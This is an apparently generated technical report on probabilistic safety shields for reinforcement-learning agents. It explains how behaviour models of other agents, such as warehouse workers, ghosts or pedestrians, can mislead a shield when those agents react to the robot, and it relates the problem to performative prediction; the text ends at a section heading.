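# Safety Shields That Ignore How Other Agents React

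## What a shield is and why it must predict other agents

A safety shield is a filter between an agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the environment and a safety requirement, such as "never collide with anyone", and blocks or replaces actions that carry too much risk. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. Such an agent finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it, and a good score at the end of training doesn't prove that it will act safely. The shield applies the same checks however well the agent has been trained.

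The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield in advance from a precise statement of the safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment. The shield must ensure that the requirement always holds while interfering as little as possible. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to two litres a second, possibly with no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve then could fill the tank before the valve can be closed.

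Physics determines what a tank does next, but people and other machines are harder to predict. For example, when a delivery robot and a warehouse worker approach opposite ends of a narrow corridor with room for only one of them, whether the robot can safely enter depends on what the worker does in the next few seconds. A shield on the robot must therefore predict the worker's behaviour. The robot, which carries the shield, is the ego agent. The worker, whom the shield does not control, is a co-player, and the shield's prediction of the worker is its behaviour model.

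The worker is also watching the robot, and may step back when it rolls forward or speed up to get through first. A reaction is a change like this in a co-player's behaviour, caused by what the ego agent does or plans or by what others know about it. Many behaviour models do not represent reactions.

### The corridor as a Markov decision process

Most probabilistic shields represent the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P* and a reward function *R*. In the corridor, a state records where the robot is, where the worker is and whose turn it is. The robot's actions are to wait, enter or back up. *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *R* rewards the robot for deliveries. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and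 action.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The shield can ignore rewards, which makes its model far smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reports that one Pac-Man maze needed about 10¹² states for safety, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game.

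Only one agent makes choices in an MDP. The worker's moves are part of the transition probabilities *P*, as are the effects of wind and slippery floors.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the robot chooses an action. If it acts before, it removes the unsafe actions and the robot chooses from the rest. For example, it might remove "enter" and leave "wait" and "back up". If it acts after, the robot chooses freely, and the shield replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe, for example by changing "enter" to "wait".

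*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Filtering beforehand leaves the final decision with the learner, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Correction afterwards works with any algorithm, and with a finished policy without retraining it. During training, however, the robot learns something false if it chooses "enter", the shield substitutes "wait", and the reward is credited to "enter". The review recommends crediting the reward to the action that was executed.

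### How much risk is too much

Either placement needs a test of whether an action is safe enough. Jansen and colleagues start from a number val(*a*), the lowest achievable probability of a safety violation after the ego agent takes action *a*. "Lowest achievable" means that the agent behaves as safely as it can from then on. Their shield, the δ-shield, allows *a* if

δ · val(*a*) ≤ the smallest val of any available action,

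where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks.

Suppose the behaviour model gives the worker a 0.1 chance of walking into the corridor in the next few seconds, whatever the robot does. If the robot has also entered, they collide half the time even with its best evasive driving, so val(enter) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the robot waits at the mouth, a worker coming out still bumps into it, say, one time in five, so val(wait) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Take δ = 0.5. The shield allows waiting, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 is below 0.02, but blocks entering, since 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 exceeds 0.02. With δ = 0.4, entering would just pass. The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0.

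Because the rule compares each action with the safest one available, it always leaves the agent at least one action, but it gives odd results at the extremes. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, a δ of 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.9. If the safest action has no risk, any positive δ blocks every action that carries even a slight risk.

The other common test is a fixed threshold. The software in Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose risk is below the threshold, or the least risky action if there are none. A threshold of 0.05 would let the robot into the corridor. Both kinds of shield usually calculate risk over a limited number of steps (ten, in the experiments of Jansen and colleagues), because over an unlimited future even a rare accident becomes nearly certain and small errors in the model accumulate.

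### A risk limit that shields miss even with a correct model

Both tests share a defect unrelated to how other agents react. They value each action as if the agent will be careful afterwards, but nothing forces it to be. Jansen and colleagues warned in 2020 that a run of bad choices could still break the safety requirement. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that translates easily to the corridor.

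Suppose a robot must pass two side doors and then an exit, where it has an unavoidable 0.1 risk of hitting someone. At each side door it can creep past at no extra risk, or rush and add a 0.1 chance of a collision. The safety requirement caps the total risk at 0.2. At the first door, rushing and then creeping past the second door gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is under the limit. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 also allows this, since 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below the minimum possible risk of 0.1. At the second door, the shield considers only the risk still ahead, which is again 0.19 if the robot rushes, so it allows rushing again. A robot that rushes both times has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which is over the limit.

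The cause is that these shields do not track the risks already taken. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation tractable, and the 2025 review favors the same design because shields that track it tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

A shield can leave the probability of failure far above the intended limit. In a benchmark about managing a device's power before its battery runs out, Heck and colleagues tested an agent that disregarded safety. With an additive variant of the δ-shield, the agent failed with probability 0.479 at limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the same as with no shield. They also built up a shield from logged histories, checking the total risk at each addition. With that shield, the agent failed with probability 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097 at the respective limits,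 and the shield allowed between 79% and 91% of its choices.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two corridors, and in each it can take an action that is certain to cause a crash. With a limit of 0.5, the robot is acceptable if it would take that action in only one corridor, but not if it would do so in both. The shield sees the robot in only one corridor, so it has to decide whether to intervene without knowing what the robot would do in the other.

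The shield in these examples fails because it adds up correct probabilities in the wrong way. Tracking the risk already taken fixes this. For example, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) obtains a strict guarantee by enlarging the state of the MDP. But its proof requires known safety dynamics, and Heck and colleagues likewise assume full knowledge of the MDP. A reaction changes the probabilities themselves. If the worker's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 because the robot has started to drive differently, a shield that tracks risk perfectly will still add up the wrong numbers.

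### Three ways to treat the co-player

The figure of 0.1 came from treating the worker as a source of fixed probabilities. Jansen and colleagues model co-players this way, learning their habits from observation. The probabilities can depend on the ego agent's approximate position, but not on its next action or its policy. With this simplification, the shield can tolerate unlikely accidents, standard algorithms can compute it, and the robot can get work done. In their simulated warehouse, where forklifts meet in narrow corridors, an unshielded learner finished 16% of its training episodes successfully, and one with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit finished 71%. However, the guarantee holds only for the model, so if real forklifts depart from the modelled probabilities, the computed risks no longer apply to the real warehouse.

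A worst-case shield drops the probabilities and allows an action only if it is safe whatever the co-players do. Alshiekh and colleagues build theirs as a game in which the environment may make any move the model permits. The calculation works backwards from the collisions: it marks every state from which the other side can force a collision, then every state from which it can force one of those, until nothing new turns up. For continuous motion, Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the standard equation:

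*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over the robot's moves of min over the human's moves of *V*(next state) }

Here *g*(*x*) is a safety margin, such as the robot's distance from contact with the worker, and *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that occurs from state *x* onward if the robot acts as safely as it can against the most hostile human. A state is safe if *V*(*x*) is zero or more. This guarantee also covers the human's reactions to the robot, as long as they are among the moves the model allows the human.

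Because the shield assumes the worker might always step into the corridor, the robot may not enter while the worker is near enough to do so. It may not wait at the entrance either, since a hostile worker could walk into it, so it has to stay back in the aisle, perhaps indefinitely. Hu describes the result as excessively defensive behaviour, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) makes the same criticism of early work on robots around people.

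One compromise is to narrow the worst case the filter guards against as evidence arrives. In Hu's driving example, the car is unsure whether a person at the roadside is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres a second, or a Segway rider, who may reach 8. Once the estimated probability of "Segway rider" drops below 0.2, the filter stops guarding against the higher speed. The car can then move more freely, but its safety depends on the estimate being right.

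The remaining option is to model the co-player as responding to the ego agent. The shield then needs the probability that the worker steps in *given that* the robot enters. If workers usually hold back once the robot enters, that probability might be 0.03 instead of 0.1, so val(enter) falls to 0.015 and entering is safer than waiting. If workers race the robot to the door, the probability might be 0.4, which raises val(enter) to 0.2.

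In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) compared versions of this choice in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm reach for mugs and bottles on a table. The three controllers below all guard against the worst the human might do, but they differ in which human actions they treat as possible.

| What the controller guards against | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time | Training time |
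|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement the human arm can make | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s | about 5 hours |
| Movements likely under a forecast made without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s | about 28 hours |
| Movements likely under a forecast that takes in the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s | 61 hours |

With no safety mechanism, the robot collided in 28.5% of the 1,000 trials, so all three mechanisms prevented most collisions. Modelling the human's response saved about a quarter of the time, and the extra collisions, 19 against 14, are too few to distinguish from chance. The task was probably also easier for the worst-case controller than a corridor would be, since Pandya and colleagues made the robot arm stronger than the human one. The simulated human was also designed to accommodate the robot, switching to a different kind of object when the robot seemed to be going for the same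 kind.

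## What existing shields assume, and how a reaction makes them wrong

Behaviour models that leave out the ego agent's plans differ in what else they include about it. Of two shields built for computer games, one predicts a ghost's moves from the ghost's position and Pac-Man's approximate location, and the other predicts an opponent's behaviour from the opponent's location alone.

### Pac-Man: predicting a ghost from a zone

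In Pac-Man the ego agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts, the co-players, try to catch it. Jansen and colleagues represent the maze as a graph, with a node for each position and an edge for each possible move. They divide the maze into zones as seen from the ghost, using distinctions such as near or far, north or south, east or west. The behaviour model is a table of counts. If *h*(*e*, *c*) is the number of times the ghost made move *e* while Pac-Man was in zone *c*, the probability of that move is

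*B*(*e* | *v*, *c*) = *h*(*e*, *c*) / Σ *h*(*e′*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the moves *e′* open to the ghost at its position *v*. For example, if a ghost at some junction turned left 30 times and right 10 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model gives a left turn a probability of 0.75 whenever Pac-Man is near and to the north.

This model can capture a simple reaction. A ghost that chases Pac-Man will turn towards him more often when he is near, and the counts will reflect this. But the model's predictions depend only on which zone Pac-Man is in. This assumes that a ghost behaves much the same wherever Pac-Man is within that zone.

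Jansen and colleagues collected the counts in small mazes, separately for each ghost, until more data seemed unlikely to change the estimates much. They could reuse the same probabilities in larger mazes because the zones are relative to the ghost. They then trained a learner for 300 episodes in each maze, with and without the shield. Pac-Man gained 10 points for a dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for every step.

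| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts Pac-Man still almost never won. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the shield's ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. To save computation, they also calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the risks were independent, which may have contributed. If ghosts close in from both ends of a passage, Pac-Man could escape either one alone by running towards the other, so each separate calculation can give a low risk even though Pac-Man is trapped.

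### Snake: predicting an opponent from its location

The Pac-Man shield took about six hours to compute for the largest maze. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids that delay by computing the shield during play. The paper tests this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first and loses if it crashes. A snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While the ego snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each option at the next crossing, and it updates the result if the opponent chooses a direction in the meantime. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second.

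Their behaviour model is simpler than the one for ghosts. At each crossing, the opponent picks its next corridor with probabilities that depend only on the crossing, so they are the same whether the ego snake is on the far side of the board or right in front of it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the work, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a cooperative or truly hostile opponent may call for a model that includes more, such as the state of the whole board. They leave this out of scope because richer models are harder to build, though the shield's computation would hardly change.

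They also take the behaviour model as given. A designer might derive it from knowledge of the game, fit it by machine learning, or observe opponents on small maps, as in the Pac-Man work. In the experiments, a previously trained agent controlled the opposing snake.

The shielded learner never lost a training game to a collision, and afterwards won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, against 54 for a learner trained and tested without one. That baseline was weak, however, because the learner could not see the other snake. Its only input was the distance to the next apple. A neural network that saw the whole board and had learned to play recklessly gained less from a shield, winning 870 of 1,000 games without one and 913 with one.

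A model that ignores the ego snake could still prevent every collision in this experiment, probably because the shield allowed only the corridors with the lowest risk. Könighofer and colleagues note that a corridor is safe under any sequence of opponent moves if its computed risk is exactly zero. As long as the model gives some probability to every move the opponent can make, zero risk means that no possible sequence ends in a crash within the horizon, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Whenever a risk-free corridor existed, the shield therefore behaved like a worst-case shield. Errors in the probabilities matter when every option carries some risk, or when the designer lets the agent take risks in order to get things done.

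A table of raw counts can break this protection. If a ghost never turned right in the training mazes, its count for that move is zero, and the shield may classify a risky route as risk-free.

### When a model without reactions is correct

Suppose the warehouse worker follows a fixed rule, entering the corridor nine times in ten when the robot is waiting outside and one time in ten when the robot has started to enter. The worker reacts to the robot, but an ordinary Markov decision process can describe this behaviour exactly because the robot's position is part of the state. The shield needs one probability for states with the robot outside and another for states with the robot inside.

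The general form is short. Let π_c(*b* | *s*) be the probability that the co-player takes action *b* in joint state *s*, which records both agents. Let *T* be the physics: the probability of the next state given both agents' actions. The transition probabilities that the shield needs are then

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ π_c(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over the co-player's actions *b*.

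The ego agent's policy does not appear in this formula, so making the robot bolder changes how often it visits each state but not what happens there. A worker behaves the same way in a given state whether a cautious or a reckless robot led to it, so the data can come from any policy.

So a behaviour model that knows nothing of the ego agent's plans is correct, whatever the ego agent does, if

- the co-player's policy is a fixed function of the joint state,
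- the model's state includes everything that function depends on, and
- the data cover every state that the shield will have to evaluate.

If the co-player can see the ego agent's move before responding, the model must also take that move as an input. Jansen and colleagues handle this by having the agents take turns, so Pac-Man moves first and the ghost then responds to Pac-Man's new zone.

### How the conditions fail

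The Snake model leaves out the ego agent's position, and the Pac-Man model blurs it. In both cases the designer has merged several states into one. Call the merged state *z*. The probability that the designer estimates is then an average,

*B̂*(*b* | *z*) = Σ *d*(*s* | *z*) · π_c(*b* | *s*), summed over the states *s* that make up *z*,

where *d*(*s* | *z*) is the share of the time in *z* that the agents spent in state *s* when the data were collected. That share depends on how the ego agent was behaving. This is how the ego agent's policy gets back into a model that was supposed to be independent of it.

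Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a ghost turns towards Pac-Man 50% of the time from five steps away and 90% of the time from one step away, and that the zone "near" covers both distances. If a cautious player spends nine-tenths of its "near" time at five steps, the counts give 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. For a bolder player who splits the time equally, they give 70%. Both estimates are too low when Pac-Man is one step away, which is when the shield matters most.

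Finer zones reduce this error but leave less data for each zone, and some states may have no data. Shields worsen this shortage because keeping the ego agent out of risky situations also keeps those situations out of the logs. The model is therefore least reliable near the boundary that the shield is supposed to guard.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from a fixed set of logs and account for thin data by replacing each estimated probability with an interval. The margin on either side of the estimate is √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*), where *N* is the number of times the logs contain that state and ego action, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ = 0.001, ten observations give a margin of 0.62, which is too wide to be of much use, and 1,000 give 0.06. The shield then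 assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. They also assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and give each of these a probability above zero, whereas raw counts would give zero to any that the logs don't contain.

In their largest test, a 7 × 7 Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. But those ghosts moved at random, so they met the conditions above. The guarantee also assumes that one fixed decision process generated the logs and will still hold when the agent acts. Because Galesloot and colleagues count separately for each ego action, their model could capture a worker holding back when the robot advances, but not an influence that the state leaves out. If workers respond to the robot's speed and the state records only its position, more data will narrow the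 interval around the wrong number.

People sometimes react to something other than the current state. A driver may respond to a turn signal, which announces a plan. The designer can add the signal to the state so the model can learn from it. Reputation is harder to include. Suppose a manager tells the warehouse staff that the robots always give way. Workers now walk into the corridor more often, although the corridor and everyone's positions are the same as before. The co-player's policy has become π_c(*b* | *s*, π_e), where π_e is the ego agent's policy or what people believe it to be. If the robot followed a single policy throughout the logging period, the logs contain no variation from which to estimate this effect.

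Finally, the co-player may be learning, so π_c changes from month to month even if the state includes everything relevant. Old logs then no longer match the co-player's behavior. The obvious response is to refit the model on new logs, but those will partly reflect the shield's own influence.

### Blocking an advance that is safe

These failures can make a shield either too strict or too lenient. The following two cases are illustrations with invented numbers.

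Take the worker who enters in 90% of encounters when the robot waits and in 10% when it advances. The designer has logs of 1,000 encounters. In 800 of them the robot waited, and the worker entered 720 times. In the other 200 the robot advanced, and the worker entered 20 times. A model like the one for Snake, which ignores what the ego agent is doing, pools the two groups:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

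Suppose the two agents collide whenever both enter, and the shield blocks any action with a risk above 20%. The shield will block the advance because it estimates the risk at 74%, but the true risk is 10%.

The robot's later experience will not reveal the mistake, because the robot now always waits and the worker enters nine times in ten. In the new logs, the corridor looks even more dangerous than the model predicted. An error in this direction causes no accidents, and its only visible effect is that the robot is slow.

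Counting the two groups separately would fix this example, but only if the robot's choice in the logs had nothing to do with the worker. Suppose an operator had sent the robot forward only when the worker was far away, and the logs did not record distance. The 10% would then partly reflect distance. Advancing with the worker close by might be much riskier, so a shield based on the separate counts could be reckless instead of overcautious. To trust the 10%, the designer must either record whatever guided the operator or have the robot sometimes advance at random, under supervision.

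### Allowing a slowdown that is dangerous

The shield's own intervention can cause the opposite error. A car is travelling along a main road while another driver waits to pull out. The other driver pulls out in 5% of cases when the car keeps its speed, but in 60% when it slows down, because the driver takes this as an invitation. The logs come from before the car had a shield, when it nearly always kept its speed, so the behaviour model predicts 5% whatever the car does.

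Suppose one in ten such entries ends in a crash if the car has slowed down. The shield calculates the risk of slowing as 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The true risk is 60% × 10% = 6%, twelve times as high.

The problem gets worse when the shield compares actions. At full speed the car is less able to brake, so suppose one entry in five ends in a crash. The risk of keeping speed is then 5% × 20% = 1%, and the model's estimate is correct here. With a limit of 0.8%, the shield blocks keeping speed and makes the car slow down, which raises the risk from 1% to 6%. A δ-shield has the same weakness, since it always allows the action it calculates to be safest, which here is slowing down.

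The usual safe fallbacks, such as braking, waiting or backing away, are vulnerable to this error because other people respond to them. A shield will also use them much more often than the logged agent did. The error cannot arise if the fallback is safe whatever the other driver does, for instance if the car can stop before it reaches the junction, because the shield then relies on geometry and does not use the 5%.

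### The freezing robot problem

Robotics researchers encountered the overcautious error before probabilistic shields existed. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots that must cross a crowd. In complex enough surroundings, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They called this the freezing robot problem. It is like the blocked advance, except that the shield would block every forward action at once.

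One explanation is that the forecasts are too vague. If a planner predicts each person's path from their current position and speed, the uncertainty grows with every step into the future, until the regions where people might be cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore worked on better forecasts of individuals. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this cannot fully solve the problem. Even if the planner knew every person's exact path in advance, each path would take up some of the fixed floor area. As the crowd grew, the robot's best remaining route would get worse until no route was acceptable. Adding uncertainty to the forecasts can only make the best route worse.

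In Trautman's argument, a person's "exact path" is the path they would take if the robot had no influence. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of these paths shows a wall of people that the robot has to go around. Real pedestrians open a gap for someone who walks up to them, and a perfect forecast of what each person would do for each route the robot might take would include that gap. The argument therefore counts against forecasts that ignore the robot, however accurate they are. It doesn't establish how dense a crowd must be before freezing begins, and Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts can be enough in sparse crowds.

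Trautman's alternative is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and to forecast everyone jointly. The planner first predicts a range of paths for each person, and for the robot, as if each were alone. It then draws many combinations, each with one path per agent, and weights every combination by how well the agents keep apart. For each pair of agents at each moment, the weight includes a factor

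1 − α · exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets the size of the safety margin, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to between 0.01 and 0.1 if they would collide. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, and the planner repeats the calculation when new positions arrive. In the likeliest combinations, people and robot each give way a little. If someone is clearly not giving way, the new observations outweigh the initial expectation and the robot steers around them. Trautman considered simply predicting how people respond to a given robot path, and rejected it because a planner that assumes everyone will yield produces an aggressive robot.

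He first tested the idea on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, a real person had walked through a crowd, and the planners had to find a route through the same crowd with the same start and goal. A planner that ignored cooperation chose a longer route than the joint planner in all ten scenes. Its routes averaged 403 pixels, against 370 for the joint planner and 378 for the pedestrians, a modest detour of under 10%. The people in the video had made room for a person, so the test could not show whether they would do so for a robot.

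The second test was in a university dining hall at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the queues at no more than 0.3 metres a second. Over about three months, Trautman collected 488 runs using five control methods, including 85 runs in which a person steered the robot remotely. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision seemed imminent.

| How the robot was controlled | Runs | Unsafe runs |
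|---|---|---|
| Detailed forecasts of each person, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Simpler forecasts of each person, with cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Detailed forecasts of each person, with cooperation | 108 | 19% |

In the first two rows, the planner with better forecasts of individuals was unsafe more than twice as often, so forecasting accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. Its failures also show that too much caution can be unsafe. When it found no path through the crowd, it often sent the robot along the edge of the room, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid the walls.

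A fourth controller, tested in 80 runs, most resembles a shield. It predicted people's positions half a second ahead, discarded every speed with a collision probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest remaining speed, or zero if there was none. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people had left, and Trautman recorded no runs for it at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners in the table regularly failed.

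Trautman may have influenced these results. He designed the cooperative planners, decided when to stop the robot, and walked within a few metres of it on every run, which could have changed how people behaved. But these influences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 63% to 19% over more than 200 runs.

Later work mostly accepts this explanation but proposes different solutions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that perfect individual forecasts are not enough, and uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to get the robot moving again. The method in *Frozone* (2020) identifies areas where the robot is likely to freeze and get in people's way, and steers it around them. It reduced freezing in moderately dense crowds compared with earlier methods, but its developers conclude that a robot cannot always avoid freezing unless people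 cooperate.

Jansen and colleagues use a cruder remedy. If the learner stops making progress, they lower δ slightly, which allows more actions, and restore it once progress resumes. This gets the agent moving but doesn't correct the faulty estimate. In the corridor example, a fixed limit would have to be raised from 20% to 74% to allow the harmless advance. The shield would then also allow an action whose true risk was 70%.

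In a more recent experiment, *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a state-of-the-art pedestrian predictor on a self-balancing robot and tested it in a laboratory with a range of crowd behaviours. The predictor's accuracy carried over from recorded data to the real robot, but the robot's safety and efficiency were indistinguishable from when its planner assumed that everyone would keep walking at their current velocity. This fits Trautman's claim that accuracy alone does not help, but it also suggests that a simple forecast can be good enough. One likely reason is that the planner keeps updating its plan as the robot moves. When a person steps aside, their measured velocity soon changes, and the next forecast includes that change even though the model does not represent reactions. This works if the robot can still change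 course after it has seen the response, but in the narrow corridor the robot is already inside by the time the worker has responded.

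## Predictions that change what they predict

A planner that keeps re-measuring people's velocities corrects its forecasts within seconds. Designers can also make slower corrections by refitting the shield's behaviour model to the logs gathered since the last refit. The shield then blocks different actions, so the ego agent behaves differently and co-players react to the difference. As a result, the next batch of logs may not match the refitted model. This change in the data about co-players, caused by the ego agent's own change of policy, is called an endogenous distribution shift.

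The same loop can occur when people act on forecasts. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and give a general theory of them in *Performative Prediction*. Their theory is about forecasts, so applying its terms to shields, as this report does below, is an inference.

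### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once people act on model θ. For a shield, θ can be the probabilities in the behaviour model, and *D*(θ) describes the encounters that the robot logs while its shield uses those probabilities. The map is fixed, so deploying the same model twice must give the same distribution. The map therefore covers reactions to the model, but not co-players who change for other reasons.

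The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here ℓ(*z*; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on the data point *z*, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. "Risk" means forecasting error, so a shield's behaviour model that forecasts people's movements well can have a low performative risk even if the robot often hits them.

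Two definitions follow.

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. This compares each rival on the data that the rival itself would bring about.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. This compares all rivals on the same logs.

A designer who refits a stable behaviour model to the shielded robot's own logs gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that this makes stability simple to test. The designer collects data under current conditions, fits the best model to them, and checks whether it beats the one in use. Optimality can't be tested this way, because it depends on what people would do around shields that nobody has installed.

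### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates to the warehouse corridor. Suppose the worker usually enters the corridor on busy shifts and usually stays out on quiet ones. The behaviour model has one parameter, θ, and gives the worker a 0.5 + θ chance of entering on a busy shift and 0.5 − θ on a quiet one. The true chances are

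0.5 + μ + εθ on busy shifts and 0.5 − μ − εθ on quiet shifts.

μ represents the worker's habit, and ε represents how strongly the worker reacts to the robot. When the shield predicts that the worker will enter, the robot hangs back, and the worker enters slightly more often as a result. When the shield predicts that the worker will stay out, the robot moves forward, and the worker enters slightly less often.

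Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Ordinary learning ignores the reaction and gives θ = μ = 0.20. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.222, and the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. With squared error as the loss, the three models compare as follows.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a busy shift | How often the worker then enters | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
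| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecast matches what happens when the robot acts on it. The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated by 2.5 points, but it has the lowest error. Acting on it pushes the worker's behaviour towards the extremes, which makes that behaviour easier to predict, just as a coin that nearly always lands the same way is easier to forecast than a fair one. This lowers the error slightly more than the 2.5-point exaggeration raises it.

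That is a strange goal for a shield, because the loss doesn't measure collisions or deliveries. The optimal model scores better here by making the robot hang back more on busy shifts and push forward more on quiet ones. A designer who wanted the safest outcome after everyone has adjusted would have to include collisions in the loss.

### Repeated retraining

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain: deploy a model, collect data, fit the best model to them, deploy that one, and so on. In the corridor, each refit gives

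new θ = 0.2 + 0.1 × old θ.

Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and so on. Each change is a tenth of the one before, so retraining converges to the stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the reaction is weak enough. Three quantities decide it. The sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness limits how much a shift in the data can tilt the loss. The strong convexity is the minimum curvature of the loss: when the loss curves sharply around its lowest point, a tilt moves that point only a little. Together they give a factor

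ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity.

If two models are some distance apart, refitting each to the data it produces gives models at most ρ times that distance apart. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model when ρ is below 1, meaning the sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

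Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under some further conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound on the distance can be too loose to be useful. It gives an example where the only stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −2 and 2, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2. The best fit to data at *z* is θ = *z*, so each refit multiplies θ by 0.75 and retraining converges to 0. The performative risk is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ². It is highest at 0 and lowest at the ends of the range, so every round of retraining makes the model worse.

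Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions confirmed. They propose estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model that does best under it. For a shield, that means forecasting how co-players would respond to behaviour the robot has not yet adopted.

### A warning light that never settles

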